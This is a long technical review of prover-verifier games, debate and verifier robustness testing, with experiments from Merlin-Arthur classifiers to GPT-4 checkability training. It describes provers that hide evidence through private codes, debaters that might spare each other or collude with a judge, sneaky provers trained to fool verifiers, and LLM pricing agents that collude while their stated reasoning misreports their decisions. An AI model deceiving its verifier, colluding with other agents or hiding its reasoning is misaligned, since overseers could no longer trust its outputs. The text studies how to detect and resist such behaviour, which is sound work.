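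A few failures can hide a serious problem, as an example with 14 pictures shows. In the first class, six pictures each contain a different fish, and a seventh contains six different fruits. In the second class, six pictures each contain one of those fruits, and a seventh contains all six fish. Arthur takes any fish to mean the first class and any fruit to mean the second, so he is wrong only about the two pictures with six objects. Yet every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so the average precision is 50%, the same as for the sea-and-sky code. The adversary that reads leftover words has a similar weakness, because most of these pictures contain only one object, and when Merlin shows it, nothing is left for the adversary to use.

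The paper calls this *asymmetric feature correlation* and measures it with a number, κ. In the example, κ is 6 because six objects spread over six pictures in one class all appear together in a single picture in the other.

The second theorem includes κ and allows all three players to be imperfect. Let ε_c be the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class, and ε_s the rate at which Morgana convinces him of the wrong one, each taken from the class where it is higher. If the classes are equally common,

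average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α)ε_s]

The number α compares Morgana's ability with Merlin's. It is the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur on pictures that contain a feature Merlin has used successfully for the opposite class, divided by Merlin's success rate with such features.

If both errors are 5% and κ and α are 1, the average precision is at least 90%. If κ rises to 6 and α stays at 1, the guarantee drops to 71%. Once κ/α is above about 15.5, the guarantee is below the 50% precision that a meaningless code could achieve.

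A code can survive if Merlin can use it but Morgana is too weak to. In one constructed example, Merlin identifies a class by showing pixels whose values add up to a particular number. The same pixels occur in pictures of the other class, but there Morgana would have to find them among many others, which is NP-hard. Arthur can classify every picture correctly with Merlin's help, although those pixels carry no information about the class.

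Applying the theorem means assuming that κ is small, which nobody can currently confirm for a complex dataset, and that Morgana is roughly as capable as Merlin. But the theorem applies to any saved version of the players, even if training hasn't reached an equilibrium, and researchers can estimate the two error rates on test data.

### Hiding the evidence

Wäldchen and colleagues tried to provoke a private code with census records. Arthur had to accept men and reject women after seeing one item from each person's record, and Merlin received a penalty β for showing the person's sex. The weight γ determined how much Arthur's training emphasised resisting Morgana.

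| γ | β | What Merlin did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Showed sex |
| 0 | 3.5 | Hid sex, but signalled it by selecting education for men and working hours for women |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Showed sex despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Hid sex, and accuracy fell to 45% |

The code in the second row emerged in training because Merlin had an incentive to hide the real evidence and Arthur had none to reject the substitute. Once Arthur had to resist Morgana, he and Merlin could no longer hide sex while still using it to classify.

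The researchers had removed the marital status and relationship fields from these records because both correlate strongly with sex. When the fields were restored, Merlin and Arthur reached 71% accuracy even with the larger penalty, mostly by using the relationship field. Morgana can prevent arbitrary codes, but can't stop Merlin and Arthur from using information that really does correlate with the label.

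Standard explanation methods did much worse. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers to hide their use of sex from six of these methods. The classifiers were over 98% accurate, and none of the methods strongly highlighted sex.

They also trained Merlin and Arthur on handwritten digits from five classes. Without Morgana, the error rate stayed low even when Merlin could show only a few uninformative pixels. Purely cooperative training is therefore a useful baseline when testing a verifier. With Morgana, their measure of cheating fell to zero, and the error rate rose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

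In tests with two digits, the guaranteed precision was always below the measured precision, as expected if κ and α are moderate. The gap was small when Merlin could show many pixels but large when he could show only a few. These datasets are small, and larger ones could have a much higher κ.

When Morgana was a neural network, its training diverged once Arthur became hard to fool, and it needed time to recover if Arthur became vulnerable again. A search algorithm that attacked each image separately could find the new weakness immediately.

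### Provers that agree on a story

A verifier with two provers can question them separately and compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. In theory this lets it check more kinds of claims than it could with one prover, as long as the provers can't communicate during the questioning, though they can still agree on a story beforehand.

Suppose a claim is false, and the verifier asks each prover for a detail that could be A or B. It accepts the claim if the answers match. If one prover answers A with probability ½ + *x* and the other with probability ½ + *y*, the answers match with probability

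½ + 2*xy*

If both always answer A, the verifier accepts the false claim every time. But when both answer at random, neither can raise the chance of acceptance by changing alone, so the verifier appears to accept the claim at most half the time.

The formula is the same as in Lewis's signalling game, so two gradient learners that are both rewarded for matching answers will drift away from random answers without any plan to collude. Two copies of one model may give matching answers from the start.

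Hammond and Adam-Day therefore require the verifier to withstand every pair of provers, including pairs that share a random signal. They prove that if a valid proof system exists, the valid systems correspond to approximate verifier-leading *correlated* Stackelberg equilibria, in which the provers choose a joint strategy. Because the provers have the same loss, the proof can treat them as one player. This avoids the difficulties von Stengel and Zamir found with leadership in games with three or more players.

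The theorem identifies the right equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. In an experiment on deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, the two-prover protocol didn't improve the verifier's performance. Hammond and Adam-Day explain that a simple questioning strategy solves this task but is harder to learn with several provers.

### Debaters that spare each other

In *debate*, two provers defend different answers, and a judge decides which one wins. Critics worry that capable debaters might cooperate, for example by ignoring each other's errors, even though one's win is the other's loss and they seem to have no reason to coordinate. They also worry that a debater might collude with the judge. Either could happen if debaters had goals beyond the game, such as escaping human control.

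Supporters of debate reply that withholding a winning argument lowers a debater's reward within the episode. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and both debaters have made a serious error. If neither mentions the other's error, each wins half the time and averages 0. If only one exposes the other's error, it gets 1, so training should favour exposing errors. Meeting repeatedly doesn't change this, because the two rewards always add up to zero, so no arrangement can raise both averages.

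This is a good argument about incentives, but training can reinforce an objection only if a debater tries it. A debater that raises the objection in one debate out of 10,000 has a 63% chance of trying it at least once in 10,000 debates. If it raises the objection in only one debate out of a million, the chance over the same 10,000 debates is 1%. A debater trying to protect the arrangement could avoid the objection entirely. Even one attempt might not be enough, since the objection may win only with follow-up arguments that the debater hasn't learned to make.

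The reply also depends on how the judge reaches a verdict. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a debate in which the judge and the honest debater share a code that the opponent can't break. The items are pairs of numbers, such as (3, 4) in one class and (3, 2) and (5, 4) in the other. A 3 or a 4 alone gives no evidence of the class, because each occurs once in both classes. The honest debater always shows the smaller number, and the judge assumes that a lone number is the smaller one. For (3, 4), the honest debater shows the 3. If the opponent shows the 4, the judge knows the whole pair. If the opponent also shows the 3, the judge takes it to be the smaller number and still guesses correctly.

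The opponent therefore can't gain by departing from the code. But if both debaters showed the 4, the judge would wrongly choose (5, 4). The Merlin-Arthur game penalises this code because Arthur judges Morgana's selection without seeing Merlin's.

### High prices without an agreement

Researchers can use simulated markets to test how long a profitable alternative can go untried. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies sellers that use *Q-learning*. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table of the estimated long-term value of each action in each situation. It updates one entry at a time and chooses the action with the highest estimate more and more often.

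In each period of the main experiment, two sellers simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. Each remembered both prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. They didn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of periods, their profits were about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Collusion was weaker but still substantial with three or four sellers.

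When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers interpreted this response as punishment. The interpretation matters because economists distinguish collusion, in which the threat of punishment makes a price cut unprofitable, from high prices that persist because the sellers haven't learned to do better.

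*Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls these two cases *genuine* and *spurious*, and proves that Q-learning sellers can get locked into the spurious kind. How the sellers learn seems to matter. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that collusion doesn't occur if the algorithms update their estimates for all actions together, instead of only for the action they took.

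Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market and then froze them. On average, prices were 67% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers reproduced the apparent punishment, but several results suggest that it isn't a deliberate response to cheating:

- In 960 pairs, a seller also cut its price after the researchers forced its rival to *raise* its price to the monopoly level.
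- When the sellers faced a program that cooperated until someone undercut it and then punished forever, 77% of them undercut it within four periods.
- In 92% of pairs, a price cut lasting one period was unprofitable. But the best possible plan against the same frozen rival raised a seller's profits by 17.5% on average.

The sellers never tried the plan that would have earned them more. Five pairs trained with a stopping rule like the original one still missed out on 10.4% in earnings. Debaters could miss a winning objection in the same way. These results also show that ruling out a simple deviation isn't enough, because a longer plan may still do better.

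The high prices also depended on which sellers were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen sellers from different training runs, the price measure fell from 67% to 13%. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar drop in profits, from 85% to about 20%, before their rematched sellers learned to coordinate again. Each original pair had developed a convention that worked only between the two of them, much like a private code.

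Slow learning doesn't explain every case, however. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) used a more advanced reinforcement learning method in the same kind of market. In some runs, the sellers learned collusive prices much faster than the Q-learning sellers had, and their strategies were best responses to each other, so no seller could have earned more by changing its strategy alone.

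The objection about speed also applies less to language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that they can work from written instructions in many environments, whereas Q-learning often needs long training. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in markets with two or three sellers and compared their behaviour with their written reasoning. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but its stated reasoning didn't match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning matched best also kept prices above the competitive level. Reading the models' reasoning was therefore not a reliable way to prevent collusion.

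*Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided markets among themselves without communicating. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cautions that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in simplified markets, while real companies use different models, instructions and information.

### What a single exchange lacks

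Sellers can collude on prices only if they meet repeatedly, remember what happened, and can see whether a rival has cut its price. The basic prover-verifier game has none of these features, because each problem is a single exchange and the next one starts afresh.

Suppose that in the three-message game the prover is informative, and the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 50% of false ones. Each player then has an average loss of 0.58 bits, compared with 1 bit when they babble. In a single exchange, the verifier would abandon this arrangement, because becoming fully accurate would cut its loss to zero. But if the game were repeated and the prover could see the verifier's rule, the prover could threaten to stay silent from then on if the verifier changed it. The verifier would then do better to keep accepting half of all false claims, as long as it gave each round more than about 58% of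 the weight of the round before.

Ordinary training repeats the game many times, but a player that follows its partial gradient doesn't weigh future punishment against immediate gain, so a bargain enforced by threats is unlikely. Spurious coordination can still arise because it doesn't need threats. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work in which algorithms that couldn't punish each other still reached high prices. Private codes don't need threats either. Threats could become practical if the prover and verifier were long-lived language-model agents that met repeatedly and remembered each other's earlier decisions.

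## Testing a trained verifier against new provers

A verifier that is right 99% of the time during training may be checking evidence, sharing a private code with its prover, or relying on what Anil and colleagues call a *tell*, a feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the label. Suppose the prover's weights produce slightly larger numbers in its messages when the claim is false. The verifier can then learn to reject large numbers without looking at the input, and be as accurate as if it had checked every proof. The prover has an incentive to remove the tell, but training may stop before it does. To find out what the verifier has learned, researchers have to pair it with a prover it didn't train with.

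### Freezing the verifier

In the frozen-verifier test, Anil and colleagues fix the verifier's weights and then attack it in two ways:

1. They continue to train the prover, which can now adapt to a verifier that doesn't adapt back. They found that 500 gradient steps brought the prover close to convergence.
2. They set the prover aside and adjust the messages directly. For each input, they start from the prover's message and change its numbers to raise the verifier's score for "yes" as far as possible. They use L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, for up to 300 steps. It nearly always stopped sooner because the message had almost stopped changing or the slope was almost zero.

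They then measure how many true claims the verifier accepts and how many false ones it rejects. Both figures are necessary, since a verifier that accepts everything gets a perfect score on true claims.

Neither attack has to reproduce the telltale patterns in the old prover's messages. The second is more thorough because it can choose the best message for each claim separately, which a prover network with shared weights can't always do.

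The test follows the order of moves in a verifier-leading game. Freezing the verifier's weights commits it to a strategy, and the attack approximates the prover's best response. Training the prover corresponds to the game in which the prover chooses its strategy before learning the problem, while optimising the messages corresponds to the game in which it learns the problem first. A verifier that makes no errors against a true best response meets the verifier-leading condition, because no other commitment could do better. If it makes a few errors, the test doesn't show whether a better commitment exists.

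### Errors and exploitability

Game theorists measure this kind of weakness by *exploitability*, which is how much a player could gain by switching to a best response. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it for a pair of strategies in a zero-sum game. For the spot-check game, where F is the probability that the verifier is wrong, their definition becomes

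exploitability = ½ × (highest F against this verifier − lowest F against this prover)

Exploitability here equals (|*x*| + |*y*|)/2, where *x* and *y* are again how far the verifier's and the prover's probabilities of choosing step 1 are from ½. On a cycle of radius 0.4, exploitability is 0.2 both when *x* = 0.4 and *y* = 0 and when *x* = 0 and *y* = 0.4, but a new prover can fool the verifier much more easily in the first case, as the earlier section showed. A team that wants to use the verifier without its training partner needs only |*x*|, which the frozen-verifier test estimates.

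The test should count the verifier's errors instead of the players' gains from switching strategies. At a babbling equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching, so exploitability is zero. But a verifier that ignores the prover's message and accepts half of all claims fails the frozen-verifier test, because it rejects only half of the false claims.

For some games, a computer can find the best response exactly. Rudolph and colleagues released programs that do this in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points. In larger games, an attacker has to learn its response. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) freeze one player and train an attacker against it, using reinforcement learning and search. The attacker's result is a lower bound on how exploitable the frozen player is, since the true best response does at least as well.

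In two small games, their neural attackers achieved 86% to 97% of the exact value. Against a poker agent that always calls, the learned attacker found only 69% of the possible winnings, while an older method built on a simple poker rule found 99%. Against an agent that plays at random, the learned attacker found 99% and the older method 65%. Trying two different attacks, as Anil and colleagues do, is therefore a useful precaution.

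Pairing the verifier with provers from other training runs is a weaker test. Timbers and colleagues matched a nearly unexploitable poker program against a flawed agent, and the program won only 30% of what a best response would have won. Its strategy was hard to beat, but nobody had trained it to exploit that agent.

### The erasure game and the blue plus

Anil and colleagues ran the test on verifiers trained in two ways. In adversarial training, the prover always argues for "yes". In collaborative training, the baseline, it argues for the correct label, so the verifier never trains against a prover that argues for the wrong one.

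Their first experiment used the erasure game with 16 messages: 0, 1 and 14 kinds of blank. The prover had two hidden layers and the verifier had one, each 100 units wide, and the verifier made five updates for every prover update. After about 400 iterations, the verifier had learned to accept only a 1.

In the second experiment, the task was to find a blue plus in a 10 × 10 image. The verifier looks at the image through four movable windows, each half as wide and half as high as the image. The prover's message is a list of 32 numbers that serves only to move the windows. A linear classifier then gives a verdict based on what the windows show. Together the windows could cover the whole image, but a linear classifier is poorly suited to finding a plus that could be anywhere, so it needs the prover to move the windows until the plus appears in a familiar position.

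The researchers also kept the windows from rotating or changing size, mainly to make the results easier to inspect, but they report that training succeeds without these restrictions. They used label smoothing of 0.05 and increased the number of prover updates as described earlier.

| | Adversarial: retrained prover | Adversarial: optimised messages | Collaborative: retrained prover | Collaborative: optimised messages |
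|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure game, true claims accepted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Erasure game, false claims rejected | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Blue plus, true claims accepted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blue plus, false claims rejected | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Anil and colleagues call the figures for false claims "precision" in some places and "specificity" in others. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and it can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. The figures therefore make sense only as specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects.

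Under attack, the collaborative verifiers were no better than a rule that accepts everything. One likely reason in the erasure game is that a cooperative prover can use some of the blanks to mean 1, and a new prover can send the same blanks when the bit is 0. The contrast between 1.0 and 0.0 is less dramatic than it looks because this game has only one false claim, and once the attack has converged, the verifier is likely to reject that claim either every time or never.

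The blue-plus result is more informative because there are many different images. When the claim was true, one window consistently showed the blue plus in the same position. When it was false, the prover directed the verifier to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The 0.99 also shows why the second attack is necessary, since for about 1% of false claims some message would have fooled the verifier but the retrained prover didn't send it.

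### How often training succeeds

These scores show that training can produce a sound verifier, or a nearly sound one in the blue-plus task, but they don't show how often it does. In the erasure game, Anil and colleagues continued training until the frozen verifier passed the test, so a score of 1.0 was the condition for stopping. The convergence proof for that game gives some reason to expect success from other starting points too, but there is no such proof for the blue-plus task.

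For the blue plus, the researchers report the best of four runs with different random seeds. If each run had only a one-in-five chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed 59% of the time. They also report the best checkpoint within a run, chosen by its accuracy against optimised messages, because the verifier's performance tended to fluctuate during training. Using the final weights instead might give a much worse verifier. The researchers had also pretrained the prover to solve the task, which gave it a head start.

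Choosing the best checkpoint is a reasonable way to get a good verifier, even if most checkpoints are bad, but the score used to select it will tend to be too favourable. Testing the chosen verifier again on new images and with a different attack would give a fairer estimate. Anil and colleagues warn that deploying such systems before confirming that training has reached an equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

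### Learning to ask questions

Hammond and Adam-Day provide better evidence of reliability, on a different task, because they average over ten seeds. The verifier has to decide whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the nodes of one would turn it into the other. They generated 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 nodes and kept a fifth for testing. The prover's graph network had five layers and the verifier's had only two, which limited how many pairs the verifier could tell apart on its own.

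They trained the players for 5,000 steps with independent PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which each player learns separately and treats the others as part of its environment. In a multi-round exchange between one prover and one verifier, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Debate brought no improvement, and neither did the single-message game of Anil and colleagues or the multi-round game with two provers.

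Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the task having a simple solution based on questions. The verifier picks a random node in one graph and asks the prover for the matching node in the other. If the prover can supply a similar node, the graphs are probably isomorphic. The verifier can't ask questions in the single-message game, and having several provers makes the strategy harder to learn.

The single-message result also depends on the size of the messages. A complete list of matching nodes would prove that two graphs are isomorphic, but each message in this experiment could name only a pair of nodes, so a single-message game with longer messages might do better.

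Even the successful protocol needed a dataset of 10,000 pairs before the verifier's accuracy jumped. The comparison between protocols uses new graphs but the same provers as in training, so it doesn't show whether the verifier is sound. Some differing graphs may contain nodes that a two-layer network can't tell apart, and a prover trained against the frozen verifier could learn to find those nodes.

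### What a failed attack rules out

An attack can fail because the verifier has no weakness or because the attacker got stuck. GAN researchers face this problem when they estimate the *duality gap*, which is exploitability without the factor of ½. The usual method trains each network further against a frozen copy of the other. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, show that the estimate can be close to zero even when a player could do better with different weights, because the gradient at its current weights is zero. They suggest making small random changes to the attacker's weights before training it.

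If the verifier stays frozen at *x* = 0 in the earlier game, where the prover maximises (*x* + *y*)² − *y*²/2, the prover's payoff is *y*²/2. The slope of this payoff is zero at *y* = 0, so further training leaves the prover there. If the prover starts at *y* = 0.01 instead and uses a step size of 0.1, *y* passes 1 after 49 steps. A small shift won't help a prover that has already found the best attack nearby.

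An attacker may also fail because it never wins during training and so gets no useful feedback. Timbers and colleagues trained attackers that could beat an early version of a chess program but not later ones, and they believe this lack of feedback explains the failures. They also suggest measuring a program's strength by how much training an attacker needs to beat it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* uses similar evidence for a language-model verifier, whose attacker needed more training steps in the second round than in the first.

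In Go, a defender that beats earlier attackers can still lose to a new one. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to resist it. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, then won 81% of its games against it. Three intermediate defenders had looked more robust, but the last attacker beat them too. Tseng and colleagues concluded that training had stalled for the attackers trained against those three.

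Selecting a verifier by its test score can make this problem worse. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that a model may come to resist one attack without becoming robust. They reduced the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to nearly zero by using attacks that don't rely on gradients. A team that picks checkpoints by their resistance to L-BFGS could end up with a verifier whose gradients mislead L-BFGS.

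If an attack fails on 3,000 randomly chosen false claims, the team can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than one false claim in 1,000. Testing more claims would tighten that bound, but the bound would still apply only to this attack, whereas soundness concerns every possible prover. In the erasure game, someone could account for every possible prover by trying all 15 messages that the rules allow with a false claim. But there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, so no search could try them all. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier that passes their test might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

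## Experiments with language models

A prover that writes in ordinary language has far more ways to mislead a verifier than one that sends 32 numbers. Words are also discrete, so the training algorithm can't calculate how a slight change in a word would alter the verdict. Training therefore has to use reinforcement learning, in which the prover writes complete solutions and the algorithm makes the ones that earn high rewards more likely. Kirchner and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind in 2024, with models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and later studies borrow parts of their method.

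### Checkability training

The researchers call their method *checkability training*. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers and added about 100,000 synthetic ones. Half of the problems train the prover and the other half train the verifier, so the two never learn from the same problem. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
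2. The verifier's weights stay fixed while the prover learns, through PPO, to earn a high reward from it.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of every round. Only the pool of solutions that the verifier learns from carries over. In round 0, all solutions come from the initial prover. Later rounds replace some of them with solutions from past provers, in equal shares, and keep the pool balanced between correct and incorrect solutions. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, so later verifiers learn from more varied attacks but not more data.

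The verifier gives each solution *z* to problem *x* a score V(*x*, *z*), which can be any number. For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, training minimises

−log σ(V(*x*, z₊) − V(*x*, z₋))

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, this loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the researchers add a small penalty on V² to keep the scores near zero.

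### Three rewards for the prover

When the model plays the sneaky prover, it is instructed to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Kirchner and colleagues compared three rewards. In the formulas, V is the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ is that score minus the average score for the solutions the prover wrote to the same problem in the same role.

*Signed relative convincingness* (SRC) is

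- V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role
- −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1 if V′ is 0 or below

*Correctness-gated convincingness* (CGC) is

- V if the solution fits the role
- −2 if it doesn't

The *goodharting* reward is V, and the prover has no role. The name refers to Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

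Suppose a sneaky prover writes four solutions with an average score of 0.5. The last column shows what a prover without a role would earn for the same solutions.

| Solution | Verifier's score | SRC | CGC | Goodharting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

The second and third rows show the main difference between SRC and CGC. SRC rewards a convincing solution that doesn't fit the role more than an unconvincing one that does, which violates a condition of the earlier theorem about verifier-leading equilibria. CGC meets the condition as long as all scores stay above −2, but SRC worked better in practice.

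### How hard the verifiers were to fool

With SRC, the solutions became steadily more convincing to the fixed verifier during each round. The helpful prover's accuracy mostly rose, but it fell towards the end of a round, possibly because the helpful prover shares weights with the sneaky prover. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It needed more training to do this in later rounds.

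The shared weights could also have slowed the sneaky prover down, so the researchers ran a frozen-verifier test with separate provers that were always sneaky. They trained one attacker with each of the three rewards. The attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds and against larger verifiers. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack on a verifier from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute remained vulnerable to the SRC and goodharting attacks until round 4.

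These results show that attacks became harder, which is weaker than soundness. The SRC and CGC attacks counted as successful only if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions. An attack could therefore fail by this standard even if the verifier badly misjudged wrong solutions to a fifth of the problems. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete.

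The researchers also gave the verifier *n* solutions to a problem, half of them correct, and checked whether the one it scored highest was correct. Picking at random would succeed half the time. Verifiers from later rounds chose a correct solution more often, so they had become better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as well as at resisting attacks.

Training went much the same way with verifiers that had between 0.1% and about 1.6% of the prover's compute. At 0.01%, training became unstable and produced weak provers with nearly unreadable solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions at all, and that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar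 to itself. They acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

The main purpose of the study was to make solutions easier for people to check. In the main human experiment, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. People became slower and less accurate with solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer. After checkability training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and more of them were correct. In an earlier pilot, people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But the pilot had only ten participants, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the trend.

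### When style gives the prover away

In the verifier's training data, helpful solutions are mostly correct and sneaky ones are mostly wrong. If the two roles write in different styles, the verifier can learn to treat style as a sign of correctness, and the next sneaky prover can fool it by imitating the helpful style.

To measure this problem, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to predict which role had written a solution. They report its *AUC*, the probability that it rates a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random sneaky one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the roles perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

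With SRC, the AUC was close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round. With CGC, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. The number of steps that the sneaky prover needed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again only from round 5, so the attacks didn't become steadily harder either.

The order of the rewards in the table may explain this. With CGC, a sneaky prover improves fastest by giving wrong answers in any style, because even an unconvincing wrong solution gets a higher reward than a correct one. In the experiments, the prover's accuracy dropped quickly, while its solutions became convincing more slowly. With SRC, being wrong helps the prover only if its solution is more convincing than average, which keeps it closer to the style that the verifier trusts.

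The comparison between the two rewards isn't entirely fair, however. The researchers tested which mixture of past provers made SRC verifiers more robust from round to round, and then used the same mixture for CGC. CGC might have done better with a mixture chosen for it. The improvement with SRC is also less surprising, since the researchers selected the mixture because it produced that improvement.

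### What kind of equilibrium this approximates

Checkability training is meant to reach an approximate local equilibrium of the game in which the verifier leads. The prover's phase fits that description well, because the prover trains at length against a verifier whose weights are already fixed.

The verifier's phase fits the leader's role less well. A leader would choose its weights by predicting how future provers would respond to them, but this verifier learns only from solutions that already exist. Training against a pool of past provers partly makes up for this, to the extent that new attacks resemble old ones.

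Because both models restart every round, training can settle only when new provers add nothing to the pool that would change the verifier. The verifier is then a best response to the pool, and the newest prover is a best response to the verifier. This is similar to a Nash equilibrium, except that the pool also contains old provers whose attacks no longer work. If the verifier makes no mistakes against any prover, it also meets the verifier-leading condition, but if it still makes some, training it as a true leader might have produced different weights.

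### Checking computer programs

The code study by Hammond and Adam-Day compares several protocols on a harder task. The verifier reads a programming problem and a proposed solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. The dataset contains 4,877 problems, each with two solutions. A person wrote the correct one, and GPT-4o-mini made the other by inserting a bug that causes at least one test to fail. The median bug changes seven characters.

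GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. The researchers trained both by *expert iteration* for eight rounds. After each round, they kept the conversations in which a model had earned a reward and fine-tuned the original model on all the conversations kept so far. Including conversations from earlier rounds is somewhat like training against a pool of past opponents.

Every protocol did at least slightly better than a verifier trained alone. The multi-round exchanges with one or two provers gained the most, about 11%. Even an untrained verifier was more accurate when it could question an untrained prover, so some of this benefit didn't come from training.

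An average doesn't show whether a verifier misjudges some programs every time, so the researchers repeated each test conversation ten times and counted the programs on which the verifier was always wrong. Most protocols had far fewer such programs than the verifier trained alone, and the two-prover exchange had the fewest. This is a useful check for consistent errors, but it used the provers from training, so it isn't a frozen-verifier test.

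The verifier drifted towards rejecting most programs, both in debate and when it was trained alone. It tended to reject code from the start in both cases, and expert iteration made this worse because it keeps only the conversations that end in a correct verdict. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of correct programs and 5% of buggy ones. From 100 programs of each kind, the training data would include the 20 correct programs it accepted and the 95 buggy ones it rejected, but not the 80 correct ones it rejected. As a result, 83% of the examples would end in rejection even though half of the programs are correct.

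Filtering doesn't fully explain the drift. In this example, 17% of the verdicts in the training data are acceptances, compared with 12.5% of the verifier's original verdicts, so a model that copied the data exactly would become slightly less strict. Fine-tuning probably exaggerated the more common verdict, rejection, and the data contained too little evidence against it.

Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that debate makes the problem worse because one prover argues for rejection. That prover only has to point to one bug, while its opponent has to defend the whole program.

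Their remedy, *stabilised expert iteration*, replaces the verifier's verdict with the correct one in a share of the training conversations that falls steadily from 80% to zero during training. This greatly reduced the drift towards rejection. In every protocol, especially debate, it also reduced the number of programs that the verifier always got wrong.

The new method changed the protocols' average accuracy only slightly, improving some protocols and worsening others, but it made the verifier trained alone much more accurate. The original gain of 11% was therefore partly due to expert iteration working poorly for that baseline.

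### Separating solving from explaining

In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, the readable prover was less accurate than one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports accuracies of about 60% for the readable prover and 80% for the other, and calls this loss the *legibility tax*. One possible cause is that the prover has to work out the answer in the same text that explains it, so training for readability also restricts its reasoning.

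The decoupled game divides this work between a fixed solver and a translator. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong one in its sneaky role. The sneaky translator also receives the correct answer, so it knows which answer to avoid without having to solve the problem.

The reward is based on SRC. Let v′ be the verifier's score after rescaling so that the translations in a group average zero. A translation earns −2 if it doesn't fit its role or if v′ is 0 or below. Otherwise the reward is

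- v′ for a sneaky translation
- v′ for a faithful translation of a correct solution
- −v′ for a faithful translation of an incorrect solution

The last line differs from the theory, in which a faithful translator always earns more for being convincing. In the experiments, the translator loses reward for making the solver's mistakes very persuasive. But if it makes them obvious, it gets a below-average score and loses 2 points, so its best option is a score just above average.

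The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, both small, older models. As in checkability training, each phase began from the original weights, and the verifier learned from a pool of past translators. But here each round's translators had twice the share of the pool that the previous round's had. By round 2, the shares were 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, so the newest translators always made up more than half of the pool. This helps the verifier respond to new attacks, but old attacks soon become rare in its training data.

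| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

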